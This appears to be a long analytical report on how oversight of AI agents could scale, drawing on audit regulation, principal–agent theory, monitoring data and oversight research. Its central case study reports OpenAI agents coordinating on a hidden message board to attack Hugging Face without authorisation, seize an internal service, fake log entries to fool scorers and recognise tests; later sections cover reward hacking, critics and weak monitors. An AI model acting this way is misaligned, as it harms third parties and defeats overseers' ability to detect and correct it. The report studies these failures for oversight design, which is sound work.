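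They conclude that government staff, or experts the government appoints, should carry out the most sensitive tests of advanced AI, including those that need access to a model's internal workings and those that might reveal how to build a weapon. Private auditors, overseen by a public body, could examine a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only a model's answers.

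Stein and colleagues expect a public body in the United States or the EU to need hundreds of auditing staff if the risks of AI prove comparable to those of nuclear power or aviation. Investigating a single threat, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons, might take up to a dozen people. They argue that staffing should grow with the industry's size, its concentration and the risk it poses.

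This estimate is rough, as they acknowledge. They scaled other regulators' staff to a US industry with $25 billion in revenue in 2024, but revenue may be a poor guide to how many audits an industry needs. A public body that copied the staffing of an understaffed regulator would also be understaffed. They also describe how regimes allocate the work but don't measure which regimes prevent the most harm.

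How the staff should grow from there depends on how the industry grows. Suppose a body needs 300 people now and the industry becomes ten times as large. If there are ten times as many developers and each needs an audit, the body needs 3,000 people. If the same few developers each become ten times as large, and audit effort grows with size to the power 0.44, as Bell and colleagues found for financial audits, the body needs about 830. The second case fits a concentrated industry better, but larger developers may also build more dangerous models, and the extra scrutiny of those models could cancel the staff savings, as happened in bank supervision.

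### Auditors inside AI companies

Outside bodies can stay smaller if a company has someone inside who checks its safety work and doesn't answer to the people who do that work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that AI companies adopt a practice most listed companies already follow. The staff who build and sell a product are the first to manage its risks. Specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them. A separate internal audit team then tests whether their risk management works, and reports directly to the board of directors.

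The board needs its own source of information because its outside members work part-time and otherwise depend on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer might report that a new model passed its safety tests. An internal auditor would tell the board how far to trust that report. The auditor might find, for example, that the people who built the model also ran the tests, or that they never tested for one of the dangers. The internal audit team could also check whether the company was keeping its published safety promises, and receive complaints from employees who are afraid to go to their managers.

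When Schuett wrote, the leading developers did not seem to have such a team, though he could judge only from public information. He also acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that managers can capture it, and that its findings are only as good as its auditors. Enron's directors approved the deals despite their auditor's warnings, so a better-informed board helps only if it is willing to act.

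### What laws and companies now promise

Most outside tests of advanced models began as voluntary arrangements. Schuett notes, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned METR to evaluate early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR, however, describes itself as a research organisation, not an auditor. A company that invites an evaluator can decide how much access to give it and whether to invite it again.

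The EU has gone furthest in replacing developers' invitations with legal powers. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents, at their own expense. The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents. If these aren't enough to tell whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code.

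Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no timetable for the Commission's evaluations. An alert from the Commission's scientific panel can prompt one, which makes the system closer to a fire alarm than a police patrol. Developers pay no supervisory fee under the Act, so the EU's budget presumably covers the cost. This keeps the evaluators independent of the developers, but the number of evaluators will depend on what governments are willing to spend rather than on how fast the industry grows.

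Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits every year, so a developer is examined even if nobody has complained. But agents can change a lot between audits. Claude Code's longest sessions nearly doubled in length in three months, and at that rate they would become about 16 times as long in a year. An annual audit is therefore better suited to checking whether a company has sound procedures and follows them than to checking what its current agents do.

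California's registry of AI auditors can help clients and officials find out who offers audits, but being listed is little evidence of the quality of an auditor's work. To judge quality, someone would have to inspect the auditors, as the PCAOB does, or repeat a random share of their tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

The newest promise is to embed third-party evaluators in AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for AI companies to accept such evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would match the commitment. Both promises are voluntary, and the companies could withdraw them.

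Embedded evaluators could cover what tests of models miss, because people who work inside a company can see its agents' permissions, read their logs, and talk to the employees who supervise them. They could also notice a change within days instead of at the next annual audit. Boeing's authorized representatives had similar access, yet some of them still kept safety concerns from the FAA. The evaluators' usefulness will depend largely on who pays them and can dismiss them, whether they can choose what to examine, and whether they can report a problem to a government without the company's permission.

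## Do lessons from mostly compliant people carry over to AI systems?

Small oversight bodies rely heavily on the people they oversee. Most taxpayers declare their wages even though nobody audits them, factory owners want to avoid fines, and employees who see a fraud sometimes report it. An AI agent may lack these traits, or show them only in some situations. Economists and lawyers disagree about how much that matters.

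### Are cleverer agents harder to oversee?

A principal–agent problem arises when someone who delegates work (the principal) and whoever does it (the agent) want different things, and the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. For example, a financial adviser may recommend a fund because it pays him a commission. The extra an agent earns this way is called an agency rent.

The economist Robin Hanson applied this theory to AI in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had feared that AI systems would get ever better at goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or few complaints, while people gradually lost control of everything else. Hanson replied that losses to agents should grow roughly in proportion to the work people delegate. A principal who delegates twice as much gets about twice the value and loses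 about twice as much, so she still gains overall.

Hanson's main evidence is that economists have not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, all else equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and even those agents usually earn only modest rents. Hanson asks readers to imagine a 12-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with abler ministers, and Hanson suspects the child would do better.

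All else may not be equal, though. Hanson lists conditions that make agents harder to oversee, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate. A company can replace one copy of an AI model with another and record what each copy does, so AI should be easier to oversee than people in those respects. But AI agents may coordinate much more easily than people, which would make them harder to oversee.

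Critics reply that the models assume conditions AI may not meet. Most of the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they can't show that harmful surprises are rare. For example, a model might calculate what pay will make an accountant work rather than shirk, but it can't predict what happens if he can also sell the firm's customer list, an option his employer never considered. The models also seldom include a principal less capable than the agent, and they usually assume that a court will enforce the contract.

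This reply weakens Hanson's evidence but doesn't show that he is wrong. Every economic model leaves things out, and people already hire experts whose options they don't fully understand. The size of the losses from AI agents therefore needs to be measured. A comment on Hanson's post describes an early attempt by Phelps and Ranson in 2023. They tested agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that shopped online for a person, and both overrode that person's goals. GPT-3.5 adapted its behaviour more subtly to what each side knew, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its training. The more capable model was not clearly harder to oversee, but both are now obsolete.

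Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more pessimistic than Hanson. He argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents, because the agents make decisions that people can't interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. In his example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months from a $100,000 investment. The user doesn't say which methods are off limits or when the agent should ask for permission. A human employee would fill many of these gaps from experience.

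Speed alone doesn't have to defeat oversight, since stock exchanges already use automatic controls to stop trading that is too fast for people to follow. Decisions that nobody can interpret are harder to oversee, because an overseer who doesn't know why an agent acted can't easily predict what it will do next. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to settle who is liable for harm. Liability would direct the threat of punishment at companies and users, who can pay fines.

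Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, assumes instead that AI agents respond to rewards and penalties. In his model, a designer chooses how many agents to put on a team and how to reward them. The best team size depends on conditions such as uncertainty and the cost of resources, but the best reward for each agent does not. The same holds when an AI supervisor monitors the team, although the supervisor needs incentives of its own.

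Ray's model assumes identical agents that weigh rewards against costs, and it concerns getting work done efficiently, not preventing disasters. But it points to a choice most oversight bodies don't have. A company can choose to run no more AI agents than it can check, whereas the IRS can't decide how many taxpayers to oversee.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a collective of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. OpenAI also let outsiders investigate at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.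 They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It unintentionally gave many of them an impossible task, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not get them what the task required. These agents began looking for ways to cheat, and in the process some found that they could leave one another messages.

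About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board. Between July 8 and July 13 they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that nearly all the other agents ran on.

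The agents divided the work, gave one another assignments and agreed on who could change shared files. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Coordination sometimes broke down, and some agents ignored requests to wait.

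The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's software would score their work, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scoring software and 21 as wanting to help other agents, though the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

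People at both companies noticed parts of the agents' activity at different times. The table combines the accounts of OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still leaving messages in late June |
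| June 27 | OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to a security test but advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert after the agents had overloaded an internal service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down, and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cut off the attackers | It disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible |
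| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring software flagged further activity inside the company | Staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the main attack on July 11 to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Its monitoring software had covered some of the relevant activity, but in early July its incident response leaders did not realise that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI held information that its decision-makers lacked, as BaFin did when a complaint about Wirecard never reached its accounting team.

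### How much one incident can show

The incident proves that hundreds of AI agents can coordinate to break rules without anyone telling them to, but it doesn't show how often they will. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in. But these were agents that had found the board, often while looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of others. Nearly all of the 700 attackers were also copies of two models from the same company, so they don't count as 700 separate pieces of evidence about AI.

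OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. OpenAI had also trained its research model while an earlier message board existed, so the model may have learned to look for one. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took assignments from strangers.

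Some of this behaviour may be less unusual than the attack. OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards since May, in training runs unrelated to computer security. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have done so too. The investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

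### Conscience and punishment

Many people declare income that they could safely hide. Training can give an AI system a similar reluctance to break rules, and some of the agents showed it. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", meaning that Hugging Face was off limits. Another recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. A third avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using access it was not entitled to. A fourth considered asking a researcher for data by email, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the other agents for their consent, and ethical concerns stopped them from going ahead.

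Such concerns seldom stopped other agents. Some seemed to treat the message board as the authority on what they were allowed to do. One noted that no other agent had asked it to hold back and concluded that it was free to go ahead. If people feel less discomfort about cheating when others cheat, the same may be true of agents that can read about one another's violations.

Compliance also depended heavily on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacks the systems around it while working on the same kind of task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI made this measurement itself and has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Still, the result suggests that developers can make agents much more compliant. It also suggests that a change of instructions can undo much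 of the improvement, whereas overseers of people can usually expect them to keep their consciences when their instructions change.

The threat of punishment works on people because they have money, careers and freedom to lose. An AI agent has none of these, but the agents did try to avoid failing their tasks. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work. Many held back from using it because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. OpenAI had no such scorer, so the expectation of an audit was enough to discourage the simplest way of cheating, much as rare audits may deter taxpayers who overestimate the risk.

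Expecting an audit also led agents to work on hiding evidence. Of the agents whose records the investigators examined, at least 20 percent showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7 percent had successfully faked entries in small tests. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. Like the Indonesian officials who gave more jobs to relatives when they expected an audit, the agents looked for violations the check would miss.

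These agents had little to gain by complying, because an honest attempt at an impossible task was certain to fail. Agents that believed they had already ruined their chances had even less to lose, and other agents recruited them for experiments that could end their runs. Penalties might work better if an agent could also earn a good score by reporting that a task was impossible. For now, it seems safer to penalize the companies that run the agents, as Kolt's emphasis on liability implies.

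### Witnesses that are copies of the offender

Employees often expose corporate fraud because they see what inspectors don't. An AI agent could be an even better witness, since it can read thousands of messages and has no job to lose. Yet in July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI's monitoring software raised the alarm. The agent that refused to join did not report what was happening, though a report would have been more useful to an overseer than its refusal.

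Having many witnesses helps only if they decide independently. If 700 agents each independently had a 1 percent chance of alerting a person, at least one almost certainly would. If they were copies that all reached the same decision, the chance of any alert would be 1 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement suggests that using a different model from the same developer isn't enough to make a witness independent.

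This could also work in the overseer's favour. If a developer managed to train a model to report violations reliably, the developer would have a witness wherever a copy was running, which no employer can achieve with its staff. The developer would still have to make sure that reports reached a person who would act on them, and that other agents couldn't persuade the model not to report.

### When all the copies fail together

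Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a 1 percent chance of misbehaving. If they misbehave independently, about 100 will misbehave, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. A random sample of 300 agents has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that misbehaves.

Now suppose that all 10,000 agents share a flaw that makes them misbehave in one particular situation, which has a 1 percent chance of occurring. Each agent is as likely to misbehave as before, but now either none of them will or all 10,000 will. Until the situation occurs, even examining every agent's conduct will find nothing wrong. Afterwards, checking any one agent will reveal the problem in all of them.

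| | Independent violations | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of offenders | 100 | 100 |
| Actual number of offenders | Usually 70 to 130 | 0 or 10,000 |
| Chance that 300 checks find an offender before the trigger | Not applicable | 0 |
| Chance that 300 checks find an offender once violations have occurred | 95% | 100% |

The two cases require different kinds of oversight. A body that can deal with 200 offenders at a time would almost never be overwhelmed by independent violations. If the violations share a trigger, the same body would have nothing to do 99 percent of the time and 50 times as many offenders as it can handle the rest of the time. The one check that reveals the flaw also has to come soon enough to limit the harm. If every agent can do serious damage within a minute, finding the flaw an hour later mainly helps with repairing the damage.

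The agents in the Hugging Face incident fell between these extremes. On July 11, after one agent made a breakthrough, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours. A reviewer who read a few agents' records on July 9 would have seen no sign of this attack, but would have found agents cheating and sending forbidden messages, which was reason enough to stop the test. This suggests that agents that share a flaw may show some warning signs before their most serious misconduct.

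People also fail together, as when the overseers of Wirecard took reassurance from one another. But people differ in background and circumstances, so a single event rarely makes nearly all of them break the same rule at once. An overseer of identical agents should assume that this can happen.

The overseer can adapt by sampling situations instead of copies. Testing 300 copies on the same task may reveal little more than testing one. If one agent is tested in 300 different situations, and 1 percent of all such situations set off the flaw, the chance of seeing it is again 95 percent. But the situations have to include the kind that will cause trouble. OpenAI did not intend to give its agents impossible tasks, so it might not have thought to test what they would do with one.

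### Tests that an agent can recognise

A surprise inspection is informative because the people inspected can't prepare for it. The private auditors in Gujarat did not know which of their readings the engineering colleges would repeat, so they had to be careful with all of them. An AI agent may be able to tell a test from real work, since tests often have unusual instructions, simplified surroundings or a published description.

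The agents in OpenAI's security test identified which test they were taking. They read the paper describing it, used the paper to infer how the scoring might work, and planned their conduct around the checks they expected. They got the scoring wrong, but the episode shows that a model can identify a test and act on what it has read about it.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 percent of real tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, testers will see violations in only 1 percent of them. In general:

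observed rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Testers would need about 300 tests instead of 60 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation. If the model recognised every test, no number would be enough. Testers who don't know how many tests the model recognises can't calculate the real violation rate from the observed one.

Behaviour in a test can also be worse than in ordinary use. OpenAI's 100-fold difference between settings suggests that the original test would have badly overstated how often the model attacks systems when running in ChatGPT. Changes in instructions and software could have caused the difference whether or not the model recognised that it was being tested. Either way, a result from one setting is weak evidence about another.

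Checking real work after the agent has finished it avoids much of this problem. An agent can't tell which of its actions a reviewer will later pick at random, just as a taxpayer can't tell whether the IRS will pick her return for a random audit. The method is of little use against irreversible harm, and it works only if the agent can't alter the records before the review.

### What makes AI easier to oversee

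Investigators of AI agents can get a far more complete record than investigators of people. After Enron collapsed, the board's committee had to use documents and interviews to reconstruct what directors had understood. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that agents wrote down as they worked. They could trace almost any message to the agent that sent it, and they estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

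Most transcripts lacked small parts, and the investigators can't rule out having overlooked faked entries. Many transcripts were also so long that the team relied on AI systems to read them, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

The agents did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read it. The investigators aren't sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, so the models did not learn to hide it. In that case, this source of evidence could disappear if developers began to penalise agents for what they write in their reasoning.

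An overseer can also run the same AI system repeatedly under slightly different conditions. OpenAI, for example, could change a model's instructions, rerun a test and compare the results. If 20 of 100 runs went wrong with one set of instructions and none of 100 with another, the change in instructions would almost certainly be the cause. A tax agency can't repeat a year to learn what a particular taxpayer would have done if the audit rate had been twice as high.

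Outsiders can do this only if they have access to the model. OpenAI had cut off access to the research model behind most of the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could read its transcripts but not question or retest it. The company had good reason to restrict a model that had just broken into another company's systems, but outsiders then couldn't run experiments to check why it had done so.

Finally, a developer can correct every copy of a model at once by retraining or withdrawing it, whereas an inspector who finds a dishonest accountant has to deal with that person and then look for others. Overseeing AI agents could take much less work than overseeing people, because a developer can fix 10,000 agents after a single discovery, although a bad correction would spread just as widely.

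It also requires the developer to know where all the copies are. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but on July 29 they found another version still in use and shut that down too. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what its copies have done. On July 19, agents based on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left in a shared system and used it to regain control of that system. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its infrastructure as well as withdraw the models.

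## Can AI systems do the checking so that the human share stays small?

One person can properly supervise only a few AI agents, so AI monitors will have to read most of what a large population of agents does. They can do this reliably only if checking work is easier than doing it. Mathematicians can prove that checking is easier for some kinds of work.

### Checking for less than the cost of doing

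Suppose a computer multiplies two matrices, A and B, each a table of numbers with n rows and n columns, and returns the answer C. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. Repeating the calculation to check C would double the work.

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that takes less computation. The checker tosses a coin n times to make a random list r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If C is correct, both calculations end with the same list.

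Multiplying an n × n matrix by a list of n numbers takes n² multiplications, so one test takes 3n² and twenty tests take 60n². The ordinary method takes n³, so twenty tests need 60/n as many multiplications, which is 6 percent for 1,000 × 1,000 matrices and 0.6 percent for 10,000 × 10,000.

If a number in C is wrong, at least half of all possible lists reveal the error. Suppose every coin toss is fixed except the one that multiplies the wrong number. Switching that toss from zero to one changes the mismatch in the wrong number's row by the size of the error, so the mismatch can't be zero in both cases. The chance that twenty tests all miss a wrong answer is therefore less than one in a million.

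Checking saves proportionally more work as the matrices get larger. Matrices ten times as wide take 1,000 times as much work to multiply but only 100 times as much to check, which is a scaling exponent of two-thirds. Like a surprise audit, the test requires secrecy, because a computer with advance access to the coin tosses could produce a wrong answer that passes.

### Giving a weak judge the same advantage

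Interactive proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s, let a weak checker test a claim by questioning a powerful prover she doesn't trust. Suppose a man claims that two colas taste different, but the judge can't tell them apart. She tosses a coin out of his sight to decide which one to pour, asks him to name it, and repeats this twenty times. If the colas taste the same, he can only guess, and his chance of being right every time is less than one in a million. So if he names all twenty correctly, the judge can be almost certain that the colas taste different, even though she can't taste the difference herself.

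In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to oversee AI. A second powerful system looks for mistakes in the first one's answer, and a human judges the dispute. Suppose an AI system reports the total of a million payments, and the critic says the total is wrong. The first system has to give a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the two add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and the critic picks a wrong one to split next. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single payment, which the judge looks up. The judge has done about 20 additions instead of a million, and doubling the number of payments adds only one round.

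This works only if the critic can tell which half is wrong. A dishonest system might give a long argument that contains an error neither side can find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes theoretical work on such problems by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In one of their designs, an honest debater needs only a modest amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. A later design aims to reduce the risk from persuasive arguments that the judge finds hard to evaluate.

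Most real work lacks the structure that these methods need. A total has one right answer and divides into parts that anyone can check, but a plan to enter a new market depends on guesses about customers and rivals, and its worst flaw may be something it leaves out. An agent can also reach a correct result by breaking a rule, so checking the result may not be enough.

Overseers can sometimes add structure. In *FormalJudge* (2026), an AI judge only picks out simple facts from an agent's output, and a conventional logic program works out what follows from them. Four models from one family, the largest about ten times the size of the smallest, took turns as judge and agent. Ordinary AI judges became worse at detecting deception as the agents got larger. With the logic program, judges stayed above 90 percent accuracy, even when the smallest model judged the largest. But this method requires rules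 that someone can write in logic, and the program would presumably accept an invented fact that was consistent with everything else, as Wirecard's forged statements were.

### Can a weaker model oversee a stronger one?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on how far it lags behind the system it oversees. They had AI models play four games:

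- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge chooses between them.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program, and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates and decides who won.

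They compared models by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11. To measure general ability, they used ratings from a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent in each game.

Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 13.5 percent of the time in Mafia, 10 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames when the opponent was 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability. Their estimate for Debate was 51.7 percent, barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by picking a side at random. These rates fall further as the gap widens.

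How much the gap in ability between overseer and agent matters depends on the game. In Debate, more able judges did better, while more able debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, the side hiding the fault gained more from ability than the inspector did. More able models were more likely to write a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding working faults. An overseer who can choose how to check agents should therefore prefer methods that reward the overseer's ability more than the agent's.

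Developers could also divide a large gap into steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step is easier, but they all have to succeed, so four steps that each have a 90 percent chance of success have only a 66 percent chance overall. The estimates for the four games already assume the best number of steps.

These games are much simpler than real work. Researchers told the models to be deceptive, and people could often spot the hidden faults easily. The models are also old. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current monitors, but success is still likely to fall as the gap widens.

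### Newer results on critics and judges

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles to test whether a critic helps a weaker judge decide if an answer is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, could solve 62.5 percent of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5 percent. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the proposer's defence, with or without a critique.

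In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge did less checking of its own after seeing the critic's opinion. The judge treated that opinion as evidence, much as FREP took reassurance from EY's approval of Wirecard's accounts.

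Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the experiment suggests an easy test. Before relying on a critic, a developer can measure whether it outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks its claims. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, so long debates may not be worth running.

Judging is harder during training, because the model being judged can learn the judge's weaknesses. It may then learn to get high marks without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model was trained on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's marks kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer.

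Training with a critic raised the models' best accuracy on new problems only slightly, from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Models trained with the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The stability probably matters more, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but another round of debate made up for this.

The critic could cheat too. In early runs it won almost every time by writing ever longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though the limit also kept critics from explaining complicated errors. They think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it.

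A weak overseer may only need to comment on work, not reach a verdict on it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model then revises it. This improved the stronger model's performance, both when it revised single answers and when developers trained it on the comments. The weak model's role is like that of an inspector who points out a dangerous machine to a manager who wants a safe factory. The method seems less suited to an agent that isn't trying to improve.

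### An auditor that stops looking

A monitor also needs a reason to keep checking. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an AI system that does the work (the solver) and another that checks it (the auditor) as players in an inspection game. Rewards and penalties during training replace money and fines. In equilibrium:

share of good work = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

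If an auditor gains 10 points for catching bad work, loses 1 point for each audit and loses nothing for false alarms, 90 percent of the solver's work is good. If the solver did any better, the auditor would lose more points than it gained from auditing, on average, and would stop.

Something similar happened when they trained two copies of a small coding model, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor then wrote a test meant to make the program fail, or declined to object. Under one fixed set of rewards, the solver improved, but just over halfway through training the auditor declined to object 99.7 percent of the time.

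Agarwal and colleagues then had a control program switch among eight sets of rewards, depending on how well the pair had been doing. The share of tasks on which the solver gave wrong programs fell from 62 percent to 29 percent, compared with about 60 percent under fixed rewards. On 400 tasks from another source, the share was 57 percent, compared with 84 percent under a simple fixed reward.

Much of this improvement came from the solver declining difficult tasks, and it got fewer of the 400 new tasks right overall than the version with the simple reward. It seems to have declined sensibly, though. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed 86 percent of the tasks it would have declined, compared with 58 percent of all tasks. They ran each version only once, so luck may explain part of the difference.

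In these experiments, standard tests showed whether each program was right. For work without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose hidden random review. A trusted judge, who could be a person, examines every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the others. The sample is drawn after the auditor has decided, so neither AI system knows in advance which answers it will include. If the judge finds an error that the auditor let through, the solver and the auditor can both lose points.

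Suppose the auditor flags 50 of 1,000 answers, and the judge reviews those 50 plus 2 percent of the rest. The judge then examines 69 answers instead of 1,000, and an auditor that approves everything will sometimes get caught. The rechecks in Gujarat gave pollution auditors a similar reason to be honest.

If the number of answers grows and the judge's time does not, the penalty for a missed error has to rise, as fines do when audits become rarer. A training penalty is a number in a program, so unlike a fine, it isn't limited by what someone can pay. But a model may have difficulty learning from a huge penalty that almost never occurs. Agarwal and colleagues also note that reviewing a very small share of the answers makes estimates of overall performance unreliable.

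### What companies disclose about their monitors

OpenAI has published figures on the software that monitors its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. The monitor has access to everything in a trajectory, including the agent's written reasoning, but people see only what it flags.

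If the total was 20 million, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 trajectories, or about seven a day. A few people could examine that many carefully. Less than 0.1 percent of the traffic went unmonitored, mostly in custom or local setups, but that could still be almost 20,000 trajectories, about 20 times the number of moderate alerts.

The figures don't show how much the monitor missed. Alerts also achieve little if people misread them, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face.

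However, acting on one alert can prevent many later ones. In one case, OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent, though they did not stop.

A monitor can be less capable than the agent it watches if it can read the agent's reasoning. OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced reasoning model during training and found that GPT-4o was effective at flagging reward hacking. It warns that this advantage is fragile, because a model penalised for its written reasoning can learn to hide its intentions.

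According to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also uses several kinds of monitoring, including pull request monitoring and software that reviews internal use of Claude Code after the fact.

### How many cases are left for people?

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and a monitor flags one in a thousand for people to examine. At ten minutes each, the 1,000 flagged cases take 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour days. With ten million actions and the same flag rate, the company needs about 210 people. The human work grows in proportion to the activity (an exponent of 1), even though the monitor reads everything.

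To keep the same staff, the company has to lower the flag rate as fast as activity grows. It can do this for a while by reducing false alarms, but it can't safely reduce flags on real violations. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, the monitor catches 90 percent of these, and the staff can examine 1,000 cases a day.

| Actions a day | Harmful actions caught | Room left for false alarms | Highest affordable false-alarm rate |
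|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9 | 991 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 million | 90 | 910 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 100 million | 900 | 100 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 billion | 9,000 | None | Not possible |

If activity grows from one million to 100 million actions a day, the false alarm rate has to fall to about a thousandth of its original level for the same staff to keep up. Beyond about 111 million actions a day, they can't keep up even if every flag is correct. Holding human effort constant therefore takes more than a better monitor. Either harmful actions have to become rarer as activity grows, or people have to stop examining them one by one.

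A company could add a second, more careful monitor that reads only what the first one flags. If it dismissed 95 percent of 1,000 flags, people would examine only 50. But the second monitor would also dismiss some real violations, just as extra layers of managers lose information.

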